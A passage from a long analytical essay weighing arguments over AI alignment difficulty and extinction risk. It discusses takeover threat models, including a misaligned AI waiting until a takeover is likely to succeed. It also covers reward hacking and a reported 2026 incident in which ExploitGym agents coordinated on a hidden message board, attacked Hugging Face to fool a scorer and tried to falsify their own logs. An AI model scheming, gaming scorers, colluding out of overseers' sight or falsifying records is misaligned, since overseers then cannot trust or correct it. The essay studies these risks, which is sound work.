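Readers of the post objected to its use of Olah's chart. Dickens's argument fits the chart if the steam-engine mark measures total effort. But if the mark stands for a kind of safety problem, Dickens has used the steam engine, the easy problem, as the label for a harder one.

Another objection is harder to answer. One reader accepts that a new and catastrophic fault could appear at any step of a gradual process, but doesn't see why Dickens concludes that one probably will. If the last several steps brought no such fault, that is some evidence that the next won't either. Cugnot's step was also unusually large, from a machine that stands still to one that moves. And an engineer in 1765 who thought about wagons as well as pumps could have foreseen the need for brakes, because wagon drivers already had ways of slowing down on hills. First attempts go better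 when people in another field have already dealt with the problem, but with superintelligence it is hard to know which field to look at.

### Whether slow growth helps

Kraus's second objection is that the book never makes clear why the last AI people can safely study should differ so much from the first one that could overpower them. The authors may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, much as human intelligence pulled far ahead of the chimpanzee's. Kraus thinks that without such a jump, aligning each generation of AI in turn could keep working.

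In another review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier argues that the "one shot" claim depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp rise from below human ability to far above it. Collier says the book mentions this in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. Collier thinks the evidence since Yudkowsky first made the case counts against a fast takeoff. He once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI systems have spent years in that range, improving along fairly predictable trends.

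Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. *What if AI is developed only slowly* gives the reasoning. It predicts where AI development ends up, whatever path it takes. AI could become truly dangerous in six months, or after a six-year stall and six more years of work. Either way, it argues, AIs keep improving, people can't keep up indefinitely, and more and more power passes to the machines. The point of no return comes when some group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself.

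Elsewhere in the supplement, the authors compare this with enslaving young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues quote the passage and reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. Barnett and colleagues prefer the evidence from successive language models.

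If AIs keep gaining power, there is eventually a time after which people couldn't take control back, and the authors are right that this holds however slowly AIs gain it. But slow growth can make the final safe test more informative, because the system tested is then very similar to the one that follows. Collier's objection is strong on this point. The claim that present research teaches almost nothing about superintelligence depends on some large difference between present systems and superintelligence, and the book doesn't establish one.

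The story of Bob suggests a possible difference that doesn't require a jump in ability. A misaligned AI could gain power gradually but change its behaviour suddenly, if it waited until it was likely to win. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover rises by ten percentage points with each generation, from 10% to 90%. If it loses nothing by waiting, developers see good behaviour for eight generations and a takeover in the ninth. But if developers replace each model with one that has different goals, an AI that expects this has a reason to act early, when its chance is only 10% or 20%, and will probably fail in public. An AI that overestimates its chances would give the same kind of warning. So the dragon argument requires misaligned AIs that are patient, judge their chances well, and either keep their goals from one generation to the next or cooperate across generations.

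### A chain of small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes crossing the gap in steps. As in Leike's plan, each generation of AI would align the next, but the proposal also describes how little people would need to trust the first system.

Giving an AI unlimited power and relying on it to leave democracy intact would be an extreme test, and the post observes that most humans would fail it. The chain can start with something more modest:

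1. Developers train an AI to follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert about 12 months, and check that it does.
2. They ask it to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month tasks. Many copies of the first system can grade the second. They can also set it questions about past events while keeping the known answers to themselves.
3. The second system builds a third that they can trust with a wider range of work, and so on.

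An early system in this chain might be able to seize power, but to do so it would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it trained on. That is a smaller change of conditions than Bob's move from town hall to dictatorship. Checking also grows with the amount of work, because the AIs do both.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to plans of this kind in a passage of their book that the post quotes. They say that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The post answers that a system capable of one-year research projects would be enough, perhaps in thousands of copies, and asks why it would disobey on tasks so close to its training.

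One commenter doubts that developers could tell whether an AI had obeyed. In an early experiment with training on human ratings, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the raters couldn't see the difference. An AI that writes alignment proposals could likewise learn to produce proposals that only look sound. Another reader points out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where automatic checks are possible, and that alignment research allows fewer such checks. These objections apply to the first link in the chain, and the post accepts that the uncertainty lies there, since AI systems might already be scheming by the time they can do a year's research. The post concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%.

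Yudkowsky and Soares would call the chain one more hopeful story. They say in *Are you just pessimistic?* that such stories all require the future to follow a single narrow path when many others are open. A commenter on the post defends their confidence by arguing that a question can seem open just because someone hasn't seen the reason that settles it. The commenter's example is the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139. It is certainly 0 because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, but someone who hadn't noticed this might give each digit an equal chance.

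Anyone can check that 10 lies between 1 and 139, but nobody has proved or refuted the matching step in the argument about AI, which is that a system trained to follow instructions on year-long projects will have goals that lead it to act against people once it has the power to do so. A reader who is unsure of that step has no reason to share the authors' near-certainty.

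## The view that alignment waits on new ideas

Some researchers think alignment lacks basic concepts, and that money and staff can't reliably produce them. They place alignment near P versus NP on Olah's chart. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view and also argue from the first critical try. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that would contain the missing ideas.

The first argument for this view is that developers have no theory for determining what goals a model has learned, or how those goals would change if it became more capable. When they see a model misbehave, they can train it to stop, but they can't be sure whether the training changed a goal or only the behaviour they happened to test. Without such a theory, a larger team could run more experiments and still not know how to interpret the results.

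### A field without a paradigm

People who hold this view often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense is a piece of research that scientists agree to use as a model, such as Newton's *Principia*. It suggests new problems and ways to solve them, and sets a standard for judging the solutions. In a field without one, rival schools use different methods, have no shared measure of progress, and spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. The pre-paradigmatic period ends when one school solves their shared problems so impressively that members of the others join it.

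Alignment researchers disagree about what counts as progress. Leike counts it as progress that Anthropic's models stopped blackmailing people in tests. Soares complains that AI companies use the word "alignment" for superficial results, such as a chatbot that avoids bad language. He thinks a model's good answers to moral questions mostly show that it can predict what people want to hear.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals called alignment: making AI do its tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening social problems, and preventing it from taking over. These goals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object that this makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable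 nor Sufficient*, argues that the problem isn't well defined, because people's intentions and values may not be stable enough to align anything with.

Part of this dispute is about what a word means, and a narrower definition would settle that part. But Leike and Soares could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a behavioural test measures alignment.

*The Field of AI Alignment* says the earlier hope that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster is "basically dead". It compares the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

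### Researchers who don't stack

Soares argues that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, four times as many would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with a strong vision starts a new line of research rather than speeding up an existing one. He says that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes had no synergy, and that adding John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, didn't really speed up either one. Collaborators and support staff might double the speed of a researcher with a vision of their own.

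He illustrates the problem with invented figures. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of them into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. With ideal scheduling, N people would need about

T = max(1000/N, 25) years.

Ten people would take 100 years to solve the problem and forty would take 25, so over that range progress speeds up in proportion to the number of people. But 160 people would also take 25 years. Adding people can therefore help a field while it is small and stop helping as it grows, even though the problem is the same.

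Researchers who follow separate routes can still help, because the field needs only one route to succeed. Suppose each route would take between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. The expected time for the fastest of N routes is then 20 + 20/(N + 1) years, which is 30 years for one researcher and 24 for four. No number of researchers could bring the time below 20 years. Soares accepts some gain of this kind.

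His examples are all leaders of theoretical programmes, who may be unusually inclined to work alone. Interpretability and scalable oversight have both grown considerably, and several groups work on each. A research direction that attracts nobody else for years may just be unpromising.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, its inputs or the means of dividing and coordinating the work. In the past, a shortage of inputs has usually mattered more, which is evidence that Soares's problem isn't the normal one. But AI agents could make inputs so plentiful that coordination becomes the limit. Running more agents wouldn't shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of work, though agents that think faster than people might.

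### Engineering without a science of minds

Soares also argues that AI used to be a science and no longer is. Early researchers tried and failed to develop a theory of how thinking works. Most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. He considers interpretability important, but only the start of a future science.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar account from inside Google DeepMind, but also describes what theory can already do. Scaling laws, for example, forecast a network's error at the end of training from its size, its data and the computing power used, and have held across many orders of magnitude. Alignment depends on knowing when a network will remain reliable, but theory generally can't predict this, or even which inputs will be too different from the network's training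 data.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes an emerging theory, "learning mechanics," that would support applied AI the way physics supports other engineering. Such a theory could explain how networks learn in general without showing what goals a particular network has learned.

Soares thinks that researchers who really understood AI could write small programs by hand that do parts of what only trained networks do now, and could predict strange failures before anyone saw them. But he expects this knowledge to make AI more powerful well before it makes AI alignable. He doubts that regulators could tell a sound alignment plan from an unsound one until the science matures.

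*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares current plans to alchemists' plans for making gold in the year 1100. Even half a dozen such plans would all have failed. The page also describes the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain, but nobody at OceanGate recognised an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more successful dives before its hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

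The *Titan* shows that a measurement is of little use to people who can't interpret it, but someone at OceanGate did understand the danger. In 2018, the company's director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wouldn't be enough, and the company fired him. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody understands alignment well enough to give such a specific warning.

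### Ngo's test for a breakthrough

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) proposes a test, based on the history of science, for recognizing the kind of new idea that alignment may need. Someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners readily see it would be a major one if true, even if they don't yet believe it. Einstein's claims that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration pass easily, and Ngo also lists Darwin, Newton, Gödel and Shannon as examples.

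The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses similar signs to spot bad proofs that P and NP differ. He is suspicious if the author can't explain how the proof overcomes the barriers that stopped earlier attempts, or why the same argument fails for similar problems that computers are known to solve quickly.

Ngo admits some exceptions. Alan Turing's theoretical computer might have looked like a complicated mess until he proved something with it, and physicists first saw the quantum as a hack to make their equations work.

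Ngo then considered eight ideas behind alignment research, including these five:

| Proposed insight | Ngo's response |
|---|---|
| An AI that reliably imitates people's behaviour would avoid most disasters | Imitation is harder to separate from training by reward than it first seemed |
| People can oversee complex work by splitting it into parts | People already do this, and the hard part is knowing how to split it |
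| An AI that is unsure what people want will let them correct it | Unconvincing |
| An AI that cares only about the short term can be capable without scheming | Long-term competence needs long-term thinking, and nobody knows how to keep that from serving goals |
| Developers will combine AIs that each do a limited task | This underrates general intelligence and the gains from scaling up one model |

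Ngo thinks all eight suggest useful research but none is powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. In Ngo's view, whatever makes an AI more generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default, and people who look for a way round this are more likely to find a proposal whose flaw they can't see than one that works. Ngo therefore asks researchers to say which part of a proposal would solve the hard version, or to admit that the proposal is meant for a world where alignment is fairly easy.

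Adam Shimi replied to Ngo that insights look clearer in hindsight. He thought Ngo was judging Einstein and Darwin by their mature theories but Turing by an unfinished one. He also argued that discoverers often rely on mistaken ideas and discard them later, and that a strict test would have rejected those ideas too early. Ngo disputed the point about Einstein and Darwin but welcomed the defence of productive mistakes. The test seems better suited to judging a claimed solution than to choosing what to work on.

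A missing insight might also be that an old assumption is wrong. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humanity sees no aliens if the galaxy should be full of them. People proposed many elaborate explanations, but more explanations of that kind would not have solved the puzzle. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed that it largely disappears once the calculation allows for how uncertain its inputs are.

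### Precautions and components

Dearnaley expects safety to come from layers of precautions and calls the hope for one special discovery wishful thinking. He models alignment on nuclear safety, air safety and fault-tolerant computing. He treats cryptography as an exception, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) supports him on this by comparing cryptography to alchemy as it stood before the work of Claude Shannon, and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. But Dearnaley says that air safety would have been impossible without an understanding of how air flows, and he concedes that alignment could need some abstract kind of precaution that nobody has invented.

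Drexler replies to Ngo that alignment is an attempt to make something, so it belongs to engineering. Engineers usually succeed by improving many components and combining them, and it would be a mistake to ask which component solves the hard problem. His examples are spaceflight and the progress of computers from vacuum tubes to microchips.

Others similarly think that researchers can learn more about alignment from case studies such as Apollo than from talk of paradigms. They point out that Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences whose goal is discovery, whereas the goal of alignment is a working product. They also expect theories of AI agents to be complicated, like theories in biology, so most of the work would come after researchers had a rough understanding.

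These are good reasons not to expect an alignment equivalent of relativity. The engineering examples are less convincing, because the engineers started with a great deal of science. Rocket designers used Newton's mechanics, and the transistor came from repeated exchanges between physical theory and experiment. Spaceflight shows that a huge project can succeed without a new fundamental insight when earlier scientists have already found the ones it needs.

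*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that alignment will probably advance as the rest of deep learning has, far more through experiments and "dumb hacks" than through sophisticated theory. This is the best evidence against the need for new ideas. Its weakness is that people improving a model's abilities can usually tell whether a hack worked, but people aligning a superintelligence may not be able to.

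### Steam before thermodynamics

In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi told an AI conference that machine learning had become alchemy. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, answered that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He thinks theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He adds that researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly because they insisted on theory first and nobody could guarantee that training the networks would work.

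The dates support him. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. *What do paradigm shifts look like?* adds that Carnot worked out his ideal engine by studying real ones.

VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a critic who objects that engineers built such machines on natural science they already understood. That is partly true of Newcomen, whose engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. He needed to know about vacuums and air pressure, but not about specific heat (the heat needed to warm a given quantity of a substance), which nobody had yet worked out.

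The history is less encouraging for safety, because by Dearnaley's account good safety work did need thermodynamics. But he observes that the basic rule of boiler safety is simply never to let the pressure get high enough to burst the boiler. Engineers knew about pressure from the beginning, so they knew what to limit long before they had a full theory of heat. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of pressure. People also survived more than a century of exploding boilers while the theory caught up, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to survive similar failures with superintelligence.

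An alignment method could work well on one model but give developers little idea of what to do with the next if they don't know why it works. Medicine has had similar problems. Early doctors found several ways to prevent scurvy, but many were later forgotten because nobody understood the underlying principle. The cowpox vaccine worked, but doctors had limited ability to develop other vaccines until germ theory arrived about 75 years later.

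### What the view predicts

On the engineering view, alignment should progress roughly in line with effort. If the field is instead waiting for an idea, extra effort should bring little progress until someone has it, and then rapid progress as rival schools adopt it. Researchers would probably discard most of their earlier work. Alignment would also be hard even if every failure were survivable. Unlimited retries would remove the problem of the first critical try, but researchers would still have to find the missing concepts, using the failures as evidence.

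Experience so far doesn't settle whether alignment must wait for new ideas. Dearnaley thinks much of the field's progress came in the last five years or so, as it expanded and began to work on language models. The engineering view would predict this. *The Field of AI Alignment* covers some of the same years and argues that researchers were drawn to problems where progress was easier, rather than those that most needed solving.

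A successful prediction might resolve this disagreement, but more results of the usual kind won't, because the two sides count different things as progress. Both sides would have reason to be impressed if researchers used a theory to predict a strange failure in a more capable model before anyone had built that model, the failure then occurred, and the remedy they proposed worked.

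## Whether alignment has an adversary

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of alignment with computer security works only if alignment has an adversary. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* distinguishes unintentional errors from those caused by an adversary, someone who breaks into a system on purpose. For alignment, the term has to be defined a little more broadly, as any intelligent agent or search process that looks for inputs on which a system fails.

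Bridges and ordinary software are reasonable comparisons for alignment if it has no adversary, but if it has one, better comparisons are computer security and cryptography, where designs that look sound often fail. The two imaginary forecasters who got 21% and 72% from the same base rates differed mainly in how they weighted mature machines against software under attack. Whether alignment has an adversary should largely determine those weights.

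### Average and worst cases

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast "Murphy's computer", which goes wrong by accident, with a computer under an opponent's control. One of their examples is a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put another customer's account number on his own card and withdrew the money with his own PIN. Random damage to a card would almost never replace one valid account number with another and leave everything else intact, so ordinary use might never have revealed the fault.

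Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. The chance of at least one failure in n independent random uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Random uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A thousand random tests will probably miss a rare fault, but someone who can search for it may need far fewer. A padlock with six dials has a million combinations, so a thief who tries a thousand different ones at random has a 0.1% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. Only one combination still opens the lock, but the thief can now use the result of each try to choose the next.

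Tests can be too small even when nobody is attacking. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day. For each query i, they estimate the probability pᵢ that the model will respond with some unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in n queries is

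1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The largest of these probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, so developers can extrapolate from a small test to estimate the risk of failures they haven't yet seen. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of its forecasts about misuse. But it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which isn't true when someone keeps rewording a request until the model complies.

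### Three possible adversaries

Outside attackers appear as soon as people can use a model. Some of them look for wording that will get a chatbot to give help its developer wanted it to refuse. Computer security is the right comparison for these attacks. But the attackers would exist even if the model's own goals were good, so their successes are weak evidence about whether training can produce good goals.

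A trained model could be an adversary if its aims conflicted with its developers'. This would happen only if training went wrong, and the model would become dangerous once it was capable enough to look for ways around its safeguards. The closest comparison is security against insiders, such as spies and dishonest employees, because the model works within its developer's systems. Defending against a superintelligence may be harder still, since no security team has faced an opponent far more intelligent than any human.

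The third possible adversary is the training process, which is present from the start. Training tries out many behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well, including any that do so in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The process has no hostile aims, but it can find loopholes that its designers missed. Something similar happens when people work to a badly chosen target, such as when sales staff record false orders to earn a bonus.

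This kind of search can make a rare fault common. Suppose a programming task is impossible, but one attempt in 10,000 cheats in a way that the scorer accepts. A tester who watched a hundred attempts would probably see no cheating. In 100,000 training attempts, about ten would cheat, and because only those would earn a reward, training would make cheating more frequent.

### The case for a security mindset

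A security mindset is the habit of asking how to make a system fail rather than how to make it work. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied it to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He noticed that someone could paint it on another person's valuables and then call the police to claim them.

Yudkowsky thinks people need this habit to design advanced AI. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded, opens with a philanthropist who doubts that security needs to be a separate topic in computer science. One of Yudkowsky's examples from AI is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it for training. Nick Hay, a student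 of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI could do this without malfunctioning, because it pursues only reward.

Yudkowsky wants developers to look for flaws early enough to avoid creating a hostile superintelligence. He considers it hopeless to build one and then defend against it. One of his tests is whether an AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he thinks developers should treat that as a bug, even if the AI is too weak to do the harm now.

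*Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has attacked and defended software for a living since 2000, gives practical reasons for the same caution. The author tested one organisation's software every year and reported the same vulnerability each time, because its developers only added filters against the attack used in the last report and never fixed the cause. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by training away each bad behaviour without fixing what produced it. The author also asked software teams to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature. For example, someone might enter a payment of minus $100 in a payment form to see whether the shop sends a refund.

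The post says that a system will have any failure its designers didn't plan against. This is a reasonable working rule in security, because attackers look for such failures. But a flaw may stay harmless for years if nobody is looking for it, so the rule doesn't show that alignment has an adversary. The author also found ways to stop developers from introducing roughly 80% of the kinds of vulnerability in web applications, often by removing their access to risky tools, but doubts that most AI researchers would accept such restrictions.

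### Whether training thinks back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who has put the chance of doom at around 5%, objects that the laws governing training are not "thinking back". A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable in this way, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary once somebody had built it, but he doesn't think the mere possibility of one means that today's researchers face an adversary.

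Pope also argues that an AI needn't resist every conceivable attack. Any person, however moral, would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. It matters more whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would break its values. An AI that did so would help its developers defend against outside attackers.

Pope also argues that most fields do without a security mindset, and that it would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. This argument is less convincing. One reader replied that parents childproof their homes, but granted that this doesn't bear directly on values. Others mentioned law and economics, where people have to consider how someone might exploit a rule. The number of fields that need a security mindset is also poor evidence about whether alignment needs one.

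The argument about the 99% method is stronger. A 1% chance of failure may be far too high if the failure is final, but that chance doesn't rise just because the fault exists, as it would if there were attackers. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, similarly says that developers need a very low failure rate but have no opponent working against them while they try to achieve it. If they fail by chance, they may create an opponent, and the failure then becomes hard to correct.

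The main reply is that optimisation searches for loopholes even when nothing is hostile. Soares gives the example of a program with a dozen flaws, none of them serious alone. An attacker can combine all twelve, which an accident is unlikely to do. A powerful search for high scores may reach equally strange combinations, because the highest scores often lie in extreme cases that the designers never imagined. Shah doubts that useful AI systems will search so single-mindedly. He expects them to need common sense and to be unsure enough about their goals to avoid extreme actions.

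Pope agrees that developers must keep AI systems from gaming what they are scored on, and calls this the real alignment question. Pope thinks developers have made enormous progress on it, mainly because a model that has already learned from a lot of data is better at guessing what a limited set of instructions or examples means. Pope's critics reply that most choices of training data and scoring would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset to choose well. So the two sides largely agree about when an adversary would exist, but disagree about how easily training creates one.

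Improving a model's guesses about what people mean doesn't always prevent cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at the written reasoning of models that had cheated in its tests. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the models were aware that users didn't want them to cheat, and did it anyway. Clearer instructions might therefore not have helped.

### The attack on Hugging Face

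In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of the problems were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but an agent given an impossible problem created a message board that others could find. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

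The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said they had broken in to steal solutions, but METR found that they already had a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. They had found this method within hours of starting to communicate, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

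Hay argued, in discussing AIXI, that an agent built to maximise a reward may target whatever awards that reward. The ExploitGym agents did something similar, although they had learned from training and nobody had written that goal into them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI also found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training. This would make sense if training had rewarded such communication, though more capable models might also be better at finding each other.

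The agents attacked Hugging Face from outside and OpenAI from inside. Their motive seems to have come from a search for high scores. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore weak evidence that current models secretly pursue long-term goals, but it shows that a model can become an adversary without such a goal. Pope's condition that somebody must first build a misaligned AI no longer rules out an adversary during development. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Computer security is now the right reference class for containing and monitoring such models.

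The attack also shows why average behaviour can be a poor guide. Only a small minority of the agents used the main message board, but after one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

Other evidence suggests that AI failures usually have no such common purpose. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

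error = bias² + variance.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one whose answers vary between attempts has high variance. If a model steadily pursued a wrong goal, its errors would be mostly bias. But Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

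If so, ordinary safety engineering would be the better comparison for most failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit the prediction well, because hundreds of them worked towards a shared aim over several days. Both findings could still be right, because the experiments measured errors across many attempts at tasks such as exam questions and software repairs, and those errors can be mostly random on average even if a small group of agents coordinates on something harmful. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

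Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, thinks a future group of agents could be harder to catch. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she judges that these agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. They had already looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scorer, and falsified records could also fool people who read them. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but these were small tests and easy to notice.

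## The record of computer security and cryptography

If alignment has an adversary, the most similar past problems are securing software and designing ciphers. People have been attacking software and ciphers for decades. Large programs nearly always contain flaws that an attacker could use, and developers keep the programs in service by fixing those flaws. Many new ciphers also fail, but a few have withstood every public attempt to break them.

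### Counting known flaws

Most public statistics on software flaws come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) entries, which are numbered public records that each describe one known security flaw in a particular product. An approved body, usually the product's maker or a security research organisation, issues each entry. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) groups the entries by a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

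Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 47,801 CVE entries for 2025 and about 106,000 for the first eleven months of 2026. In September, the 2026 count passed the revised full-year forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams, which was reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

| Month | All entries | High or critical |
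|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3,672 | 1,359 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws on its own, and it gave selected partners access so they could fix their software. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Epoch AI found that across 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, high- and critical-severity reports in June were more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement. Across all organisations, the June figure was only 1.4 times the March one. Reports may have risen first at the big organisations because they got the models first.

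None of this shows that software became less safe in 2026. A CVE entry appears when somebody publishes a flaw, which may have existed for years, so the count depends heavily on how hard people are looking. It also depends on how organizations file entries. Linux began issuing its own in February 2024 and was soon filing them for thousands of routine bug fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that the counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to file entries for flaws they discover themselves. The Firefox team used to group many such flaws under one entry and now publishes each separately, which raises its count without changing the browser. Help Net Security notes that a drop in the count may only mean that analysts were on holiday.

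### How many flaws Firefox had

The web browser Firefox is a better case to study, because its developer, Mozilla, has published how many security bugs it fixed. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, all fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by older methods. In total, Mythos Preview found roughly 300 of the bugs fixed that month.

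Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox had these bugs even though Mozilla had a team attacking it every day, ran automated tests on it continuously and paid outsiders to report bugs. At least one bug found in the wider effort was 20 years old.

These figures may show that mature, carefully tested code held far more security holes than anyone knew. A commenter on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) takes this view, saying that people find more bugs every time they look harder. The commenter concludes that developers should prove programs correct, because nobody can reach correct software by writing incorrect software and then repairing it.

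Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more hopeful, saying that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. Attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one hole and could spend months of expert labour finding it, while defenders had to cover everything. If a model makes every hole easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla also says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doesn't expect stronger models to uncover kinds of flaw that people can't understand.

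These two readings are compatible, since a stock of flaws can be both large and finite. But it also gets new supplies. Suppose new code adds a flaws a month, and searchers find and fix a fraction f of the existing stock S each month. The stock stops changing when a = f × S, so it settles at

S = a / f.

If developers add 20 flaws a month and searchers find 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month (both figures are invented), the stock of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000 and searchers find 20 a month. If a better tool raises the discovery rate to 20%, they find 200 in the first month. The monthly count then falls back toward 20 as the stock shrinks toward 100. Better search therefore raises discoveries temporarily and leaves a lastingly smaller stock, but the stock never reaches zero while developers keep adding flaws. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could add flaws faster than AI can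 find them.

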